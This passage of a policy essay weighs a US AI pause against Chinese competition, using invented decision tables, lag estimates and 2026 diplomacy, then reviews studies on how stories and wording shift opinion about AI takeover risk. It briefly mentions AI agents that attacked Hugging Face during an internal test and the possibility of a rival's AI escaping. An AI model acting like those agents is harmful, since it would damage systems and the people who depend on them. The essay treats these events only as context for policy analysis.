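The pause argument also depends on a forecast of what China would do if the United States stopped. China's current behavior is a response to an American industry that is advancing quickly and a government that talks about winning. Rendall and colleagues fear that Chinese leaders might come to believe that talk and start racing when they otherwise wouldn't have. An American pause might reassure them, or they might see it as a chance to take the lead.

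In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania asks why a state that readily suppresses anything it considers harmful, even vulgarity in video games, isn't already slowing AI. If Chinese leaders don't believe AI is dangerous, evidence might change their minds, so Smith wants to make China "properly scared" along with American skeptics. If they accept the danger but think the benefits are worth it, more evidence of risk would have less effect. Someone who says "China will never stop" has to assume that neither evidence nor American restraint would make a difference. Nobody has tested that assumption, so a credence near either 0% or 100% is hard to justify.

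### How far behind China is

80,000 Hours reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a similar lag of six to seven months. Abiri cites a drop in the performance gap from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. These figures can be consistent, since a six-month lag is a two-point gap on a test where the best score rises by four points a year.

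China has stayed this close with far less computing power than the United States. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to 1. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI computing power, which would limit the American advantage to about 7 to 1. The two estimates must measure different things, but both put China well behind. China's six leading AI companies together also earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

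Chinese companies keep up partly by following American ones, much as a cyclist rides behind the leader to face less wind, in ChinaTalk's comparison. They can train their models on the answers of stronger American models, which is called distillation. They can also copy efficient methods that American companies have already proved, buy similar training data for less, or benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without an American leader to follow, China would be 13 to 14 months behind.

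China might not keep its present speed if the United States slowed. If American companies develop new models at the same pace but hold each one back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies have to wait six months longer to copy it, and the gap may not shrink. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

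These are good arguments for a modest slowdown, but not for a long halt. If American companies worked at half speed for six months while China kept up its current pace, the United States would lose at most three months of its lead and stay ahead. If they instead stopped completely for a year, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models until they caught up, after about six and a half months. Even if Chinese companies then advanced at only half their present speed, they would be nearly three months ahead by the end of the year and almost nine months ahead after a second year. The second conjunct therefore holds for the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants, unless China slows down too.

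Delaying releases gives outsiders time to prepare for a new model, but it doesn't slow the work inside the company, where a model can do harm before it is released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

### Whether a lead would last, and whose would be better

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard thinks Amodei has claimed more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he has shown. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. Factories, energy, minerals, alliances and engineers also affect how powerful a country is. He adds that if AI became so powerful that none of these mattered, we would have less reason to assume that any government could still control it.

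Abiri makes a related argument against what he calls the "durable lead assumption". He says AI capabilities spread so quickly that no country can keep an advantage for long, so it is foolish to give up safety rules to gain a few months. If he is right, a short Chinese lead would be less dangerous too. But the fast spread of capabilities would also make it easier for China to overtake the United States, since a country that is only slightly behind can get ahead during a brief pause. Opponents of a pause can't consistently say that the American lead will vanish within months while a Chinese one would last forever, unless they explain the difference. The most plausible explanation is that the first country to reach superintelligence, or to automate AI research completely, would keep extending its lead. Supporters of a pause are also inconsistent if they say both that a lead is worthless and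 that American companies have a large enough lead to slow down safely.

Abiri also disputes the assumption that regulation slows companies down much. He argues that clear rules can encourage investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. This is a reasonable defense of testing requirements and liability laws, but it doesn't support a pause, which is meant to slow development.

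The last conjunct combines two claims that people often conflate. The first is that the United States would build AI more safely, which accounts for the difference between a 20% and a 25% risk in the invented table. The second is that a world led by the United States would be a better place to live, which accounts for the difference between 1 and 0.5. The second claim has wide appeal because most people who value political freedom would rather not live under the Chinese Communist Party, but it isn't evidence about which country is more careful.

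Aschenbrenner expected the United States to use part of its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They say the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. The race argument itself makes a delay for alignment less likely, because an official who believes that every month counts will be reluctant to give up six of them, and will have the same reason to refuse next year. Even a healthy lead therefore makes people safer only if someone has decided beforehand when to use it for alignment.

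Rendall and colleagues also mention that a superintelligence under American control could help a dictator take power in the United States. Someone worried about permanent tyranny should therefore give the first row of the table a value slightly below 1, which makes a pause look a little better. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan because it seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then either accept American terms or lose its government without too much harm.

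### The option that drops out

Debates about the race often consider only whether the United States should continue or stop alone. They leave out a coordinated pause, which is what many supporters of a pause want. Using the same invented numbers, suppose China has a 60% chance of building superintelligence during a unilateral American pause, and a 15% chance of building it despite an agreement.

| Option | Expected worth |
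|---|---|
| Continue | 0.80 |
| Pause alone | 0.59 |
| Pause together under an agreement | 0.82 |

Someone who compares only the first two options will conclude that pausing is a terrible idea, even though the best option in the table is also a pause. The United States can't choose the last row by itself, but it can try to negotiate while its companies keep working. Even if talks have only a 20% chance of success, trying is better than not trying, as long as the attempt has little downside.

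Without an agreement, each country's fear of the other can justify almost any risk. If China is certain to go ahead and its AI would be exactly as dangerous as America's, then at a 20% risk continuing is worth 0.80 and stopping is worth 0.40. At a 90% risk, continuing is worth 0.10 and stopping is worth 0.05. Continuing is better in both cases, and the Chinese government can make the same calculation with the countries swapped. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and say that if several powers adopt it, the result is "global Russian roulette". The two framings are therefore compatible, because racing can be each country's best move while the race as a whole exposes everybody to a risk that neither country would choose.

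The main objection to an agreement is that China would break it. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that satellites can observe emissions but not progress in AI, and that inspectors could never check every company in a country as large and authoritarian as China. A deal would then slow only the United States. The piece compares such a deal to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised immediate cuts while China's emissions could keep rising until about 2030.

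The comparison shows the danger of unequal promises, but governments could write an AI agreement that sets equal limits and lets either side resume if the other cheats. Detecting cheating would be harder. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, that it is unclear whether states would accept enough monitoring, and that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, so a deal between two governments would eventually have to cover others. Training the most capable models still takes enormous numbers of chips, which are easier to track than software, so a pause of a few years is easier to verify than a permanent ban.

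Verification doesn't have to be perfect for an agreement to be better than continuing. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China cheats. If nobody notices, the agreement is worth 0.74, less than continuing. But if inspectors discover two thirds of the cheating early enough for the United States to resume with its lead intact, the agreement is worth 0.83. The chance of being caught might also deter some cheating. How quickly inspectors need to discover a violation depends on the size of the lead. A lead of six and a half months could be gone before they discover a violation that takes a year to detect. This is one reason someone might support both a pause and measures to keep China behind.

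### The debate in autumn 2026

At the end of July, employees of AI companies published a statement asking the American government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" AI. Over 1,200 people eventually signed it, including Amodei. Interest grew after the Hugging Face attack, and in September Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

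Amodei argues that the race limits how far a slowdown can go. He thinks that slowing down enough to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and he says a coordinated slowdown could provide this time without the United States losing its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorized distillation. If ChinaTalk's estimates are right, cutting off distillation and theft could add months to the lead, which American companies could then use to work on safety. Aschenbrenner's plan is similar, but Amodei wants to start using the lead now.

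In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to "collective fatalism". People in the industry think that if someone can invent the technology, someone eventually will, so they consider an indefinite pause impractical. Martin also describes a smaller race among American companies, none of which wants to slow down without assurance that the others will. The US government could solve that problem with a law, but no authority could impose one on both the United States and China.

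Pacing may be harder to define than a pause. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still prefers pacing. An inspector can more easily tell whether a company has stopped training large models than whether it is progressing at the agreed speed. Governments that don't trust each other might therefore find it easier to agree to a pause, even though it is stricter.

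Trump rejected a slowdown, writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading China and everyone else. The slogan covers only the third conjunct, that a leader gains lasting power. It doesn't by itself show that China would continue through a pause, or that the United States would win by racing. His administration hasn't always acted as if it believed the slogan, since it has repeatedly loosened controls on selling powerful chips to China.

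The Chinese response was also hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei was asking for China's cooperation while proposing to restrict its access to chips. Export controls make it harder for China to overtake the United States during a pause, but they may also make China less willing to join one. People who want a pause disagree about which effect is larger.

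ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that later in September, at a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers a speech on 10 November in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also warned in the speech against illusions about the differences between the countries. He linked the dialogue to a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week, and another summit was due in Miami in December.

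A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Nothing announced in September or in Bessent's speech limits what either country can build. The talks are evidence that China is willing to discuss the dangers of AI, but only weak evidence that it would accept a pause. Even a government that planned to keep going as fast as possible would want to know if a rival's AI system had escaped. Shared testing methods could matter more, since two countries that agree on how to recognize a dangerous model are more likely to agree on when to stop.

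In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the incident channel and again called for the United States to hold firm on export controls. He also proposed legal speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Although he opposes a pause, he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who was certain that China would go ahead regardless, and who cared only about which country got there first, would have no reason to make that promise. Amodei must think either that such a discovery could persuade others to stop or that some risks are wrong to take even if a rival will take them.

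## Studies of how stories, stakes and wording move opinion

Using a decision table requires judging how likely an outcome is separately from how good or bad it would be. Psychologists have found that one judgment often influences the other. Someone who hears about the diseases AI might cure may come to think AI is safer, and someone who dwells on human extinction may come to think it is more likely, even if neither has learned anything new about how AI systems behave.

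### Benefits that make a technology seem safer

Dangerous technologies tend to be useful, since people ban or abandon things that are dangerous and useless. But people usually rate a technology as less risky the more useful they think it is. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggest that people base both judgments on their general feeling about the technology. They call this the affect heuristic.

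They tested the idea on just over 200 students at the University of Oregon, who rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the texts described only high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. The low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, without mentioning its usefulness. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risks from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended, but also raised their average rating of the benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

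The texts moved the judgment they addressed in the intended direction in only half of the students' readings. When they did, the other judgment moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Time pressure seems to strengthen the link. In another of their experiments, 54 Australian students rated 23 hazards. Some students had about five seconds for each answer, and the others had no time limit. The average correlation between a hazard's rated risk and its rated benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. People who answer a quick poll about AI may be more like the hurried students.

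In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the text experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four predictions held.

| What people read | Judgment the text didn't mention | Average change on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefits | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefits | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risks | −0.62 |
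| The benefits are low | Risks | −0.14 (the prediction was a rise) |

If people judge AI the same way, an enthusiast who promises cures will make it seem safer, but a skeptic who doubts the cures will not make it seem more dangerous. Hearing about high risks had the largest effect, making the benefits seem smaller. A takeover story might also reduce what readers think they would lose by delaying AI.

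Neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may simply take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good. Whatever its cause, the effect can lead someone to count the same information twice. Suppose a woman starts with the invented figures in the first decision table, a 10% risk of catastrophe if development continues and 5% with a pause, and thinks a pause would reduce the value of a good outcome by 2 points. Pausing scores 93.1 and continuing scores 90. After a talk about the diseases AI might cure, she raises the loss from delay to 5 points, and pausing still wins, by 90.25 to 90. But if the talk also makes AI feel safer, and she lowers the two risks to 8% and 4%, continuing wins by 92 to 91.2. She has changed her mind about the pause partly because she lowered her risk estimates, which the talk gave her no reason to do.

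### Severe outcomes that seem likelier

In *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), people estimated probabilities from a grid in which some cells were a different color. The colored cells stood for fatally poisonous apples in one version and for apples that only tasted sour in another. People gave higher probabilities when the apples were poisonous, even though the grids were the same.

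Harris and colleagues think people adjust their estimates to avoid the more harmful mistake. For example, underestimating how many apples are poisonous could kill someone, while overestimating it only means going without an apple. On this account, severity distorts people's estimates only when an error in one direction would be worse than an error in the other.

If they are right, people's views about how much harm a pause would do could affect their estimates of the risk of takeover. A person who thinks a pause would do little harm has little to lose by overestimating the risk. Someone who thinks a pause would give the Chinese government control of the future has a reason to underestimate it, and perhaps to overestimate the chance that China would keep developing AI. Adjusting an estimate toward the safer mistake is sensible when a person has to act on that number alone. But a decision table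 already includes the harm from being wrong, so using an adjusted probability in it would count that harm twice.

*Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a later paper that used similar grids, found the severity effect again in two of its five studies. In another, 95 students estimated the chance that a hospital would put a patient in a bed contaminated with an often fatal virus. Some imagined that they were the patient, and others that the patient was a student called Sarah. The difference between their estimates was small enough to be due to chance, so having more at stake personally doesn't always change an estimate.

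*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* found that professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia also conflated likelihood and severity, for example when they converted other people's warnings into numerical likelihoods. They seemed unaware of doing so, but the researchers had not designed their materials to test awareness.

Severity can also make people ignore probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that when an outcome arouses strong fear, people may value eliminating a risk of it almost as much as eliminating a risk twenty times as likely. Someone who neglected probability would want a pause as strongly at a 2% risk of takeover as at a 40% risk. A frightening takeover story could then increase support for a pause without changing how likely anyone thinks takeover is, and a poll that measured only support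 wouldn't show whether those estimates had changed.

### A talk about extinction at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who moderated the talk, surveyed the audience before and after and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They used the general question about extinction or disempowerment from the survey of AI researchers, but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

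Of about 180 attendees, 89 could be matched across both surveys. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
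| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers may have changed their minds for good reasons, since they were the most likely to hear of a danger they had overlooked. They may also just have been easier to persuade. The two experts who moved down are too few to show anything about experts in general.

Kestin and Soares had no comparison group who answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. Some people may change their answers because they are seeing a question again, or because they feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree but doesn't remove it. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk didn't convince them, the published average overstates its effect.

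The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, their average answer was about three times the 16.2% average among AI researchers who had answered the original question. People who had never considered going to such a talk might have changed their minds more because they started with lower estimates, or less because they were less willing to listen.

Only after the event did the survey ask people how much they had known before it. A person who had just learned a lot might decide they had known only a little, which would put more of the people who changed their minds in the first row of the table. The ranges also make individual changes hard to measure. A move from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

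Even if the event caused the whole change, a story may have contributed little to it. Soares summarized the case that AI could cause extinction for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The Sable story is in the book, but people could have responded to an argument, an answer or Soares's manner.

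The attendees also knew in advance who would speak and could guess what he would argue. One unusually good talk can justify a rise in most people's estimates. But if audiences kept raising their estimates by six points at every talk of this kind, they would be failing to allow for what they already knew about the speaker.

The audience also became slightly more confident in their estimates, especially those who had heard only a little before. They may not have understood more, since spending an hour treating a hypothesis as true can also raise confidence. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Extinction may have seemed more likely or worse to them, or they may have become more hopeful that people could prevent it.

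### Experiments with headlines and vivid readings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used a comparison group and a much larger sample in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned each person to read either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions. The headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits.

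Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as misinformation and biased decisions. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of this. In their second experiment, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third experiment, which had more American participants, the rating was slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this finding concerns individuals, and that talk of existential risk could still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

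The headlines about existential threats did make people more likely to think AI capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points and not significant after the correction. This question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone could therefore give a higher answer after deciding that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow humanity, even if they still thought it very unlikely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi recognized that the question might also mix likelihood with impact, so in the later experiments they asked about likelihood within ten years and impact separately.

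People rated the impact of each outcome, meaning how significant it would be if it happened. They gave existential risks about the same rating as immediate risks and benefits. They may still consider extinction much worse than misinformation, because the scale stops at 10. Someone who gives misinformation an 8 can't express the view that extinction would be a thousand times worse. Ratings like these are therefore a poor guide to the utilities in a decision table.

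Headlines are also too short to explain how a takeover would happen. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing the effect of a story. He surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning and randomly assigned them one of four texts. The first was an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The second was Stuart Russell's summary of the reasons to worry about alignment. The third was an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy about other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

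Before and after reading, people rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance, and no text had a clearly different effect from the others. They found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant complained that a reading offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", a complaint similar to Marcus's objection to *AI 2027*.

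The study was too small to show that vivid scenarios have no effect on experts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Given how much their answers varied, the final averages of two groups would have had to differ by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale to rule out chance. That is more than twice the effect of the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The texts also had different authors and made different arguments, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that vividness was the cause.

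Field found that people who knew more about AI safety research tended to be more worried about catastrophe. He suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, though worried people may be more likely to read them. At Harvard, by contrast, people who had heard more about the subject gave no higher estimates than newcomers before the talk, and lower estimates after it.

Longer discussion doesn't always bring people together. The superforecasters who reviewed and debated Carlsmith's report still ended up far less worried than he was.

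Stories may change which dangers people think of more than how likely they think those dangers are. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), some participants named possible harms without reading stories, some read stories first, and some read and discussed them first. In the group without stories, 79% of the harms fell into three categories: worse health, lost services and invasions of privacy. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. Their figures are equivalent to five equally common kinds of harm without stories, nearly eight with stories, and 13 with stories and discussion.

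More than half of that increase came with the discussion. The increase was in the number of harms people could name, and it doesn't measure how likely those harms are. A story can help in the same way, by showing a reader a route to takeover they had overlooked. But someone who has just thought of 13 dangers may also raise their estimate of the total risk too far, as the experiments on unpacking showed.

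Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction haven't led to sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think immediate harms are more likely than existential ones. A campaign for a pause might therefore do better by talking about unemployment, but its success wouldn't be evidence of how likely a takeover is.

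### Who answers a poll, and what it asks

Who takes part in a survey can affect the results much more than anything the participants have just heard. A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety calls for the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as a priority, along with threats like pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares compare the results of three surveys that used the statement's wording.

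| Who answered | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 American voters, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, in a survey by their student association | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at Soares's talk, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |

The talk raised agreement by only three points, to 96%. Some of the differences in the table may reflect changes in AI between 2023 and 2026, but students surveyed a year after the voters were much less likely to agree. The statement doesn't mention a pause, so someone could agree with it and want governments to pay for more safety research while development continues at full speed.

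In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people to choose between policies, which reveals more about their priorities. The survey company Dynata questioned 14,239 adults for them in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. One question was "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Support was strong in all seven countries and highest in China, Britain and the United States.

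People then compared pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal gave priority to safety or innovation, put government or companies in charge, and applied nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preference was clear everywhere except China, where it was weaker and could have been due to chance.

International rules were popular in five of the countries, but Chinese participants preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. A coordinated pause would need China and the United States most. However, the proposals were about AI in workplaces, policing and war, and "safety" could mean product testing as easily as a halt to development. The proposals also didn't cover what a rival country would do. An American who prefers national rules for police software might still want a treaty with China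 on superintelligence.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced AI. Support was higher among people who thought AI riskier and people who trusted the government more, and lower among people who trusted AI companies. Trust in government may matter because people who think officials would run a pause badly, or never end it, expect it to do more harm. The survey took place long before agents attacked Hugging Face, so it is a poor guide to how many people want a pause now.

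The wording of a question about a pause can also change which options people think they are comparing. "Should the United States pause AI development?" doesn't specify what China would do, so people have to guess. In the earlier table with a rival, a pause was better than continuing if it held and much worse if China went ahead. Two people who agreed with every number in that table could give opposite answers because they imagined different Chinese responses.

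A pollster could measure how much this matters by randomly asking people one of three questions: whether the United States should pause, whether it should pause even if China continues, and whether it should pause if China agrees to do the same. If the first two questions got similar answers, most people asked the first had probably assumed that China would continue. The pollster could then ask everyone how likely China would be to stop and how bad a Chinese lead would be, to learn whether opponents of a pause were worried about the probability or the stakes.

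The same method could test the two analogies from the debate about timing. One group would read that building superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette, a second would read that it is like risky surgery on a dying patient, and a third would read no analogy. All three would get the same estimate of the risk. If the first group favored a pause more, the pollster could check whether they also expected fewer benefits from AI or thought waiting was safer. Neither the polls in the table nor Lundgren and Tallberg's survey made comparisons like these.

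The answer format also matters. Respondents at Harvard chose from seven ranges, which could have hidden most of a change like the nearly million-fold drop in college graduates' estimates, because 4% and one in a million both fall in the "under 5%" range.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies gave people the same argument with and without a detailed story and then separately measured the story's effects on their judgments of probability and stakes, though three did part of this.

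| | Random assignment | Detailed takeover story | Probability as a number | Stakes asked about separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | No, headlines | No, ratings | Yes |
| Field | Yes | No, a vivid scenario of the near future for one group | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | No | No, a talk and discussion | Yes, in ranges | No |

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 American voters. They separately rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, and said whether AI progress should pause, slow down, continue at the same speed or accelerate. A new study could randomly divide people into four groups and ask them similar questions after a reading.

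| Group | What they read |
|---|---|
| No argument | An article unrelated to the risks of AI |
| Argument | A route to takeover, with the reasons for each step |
| Argument as a story | The same route and reasons, with characters, dates and scenes |
| Hopeful story | An equally detailed story with the same beginning, in which people keep control |

Everyone would then estimate the probability of takeover by any route. People who read the argument might justifiably give a higher estimate than people who had read nothing about the subject. But turning the argument into a story adds no reasons to expect a takeover, so the second and third groups should give the same estimate. If the third group's estimate was higher, the detail would be the most likely cause. The fourth group's estimates would show whether a story with a good ending lowers estimates as much as a takeover story raises them.

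The researchers would also have to check how well people understood what they read. A story might hold readers' attention better than a list of reasons, and they might remember more of the argument as a result. If so, their higher estimate could be a reasonable response to an argument that those given the list had only skimmed.

To measure how people see the stakes, the survey could ask them to compare takeover with other disasters, such as a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and to say how much the world would lose if new medicines arrived five years later. Separate groups should answer the questions about probability and stakes, so that neither set of answers influences the other. A third group could answer only whether they support a pause, alone or with China. If the story increased support for a pause but changed neither people's probability estimates nor their view of the stakes,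 people might be neglecting probability, or the story might have made them think a pause would work better. Asking about the risk of takeover during a pause would help distinguish these explanations.

If estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 points, each group in the experiment would need roughly 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and about 2,500 to detect a 2-point difference. Asking about probability, stakes and support in separate groups would triple the total. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect of the detail outlasts their memory of the story.
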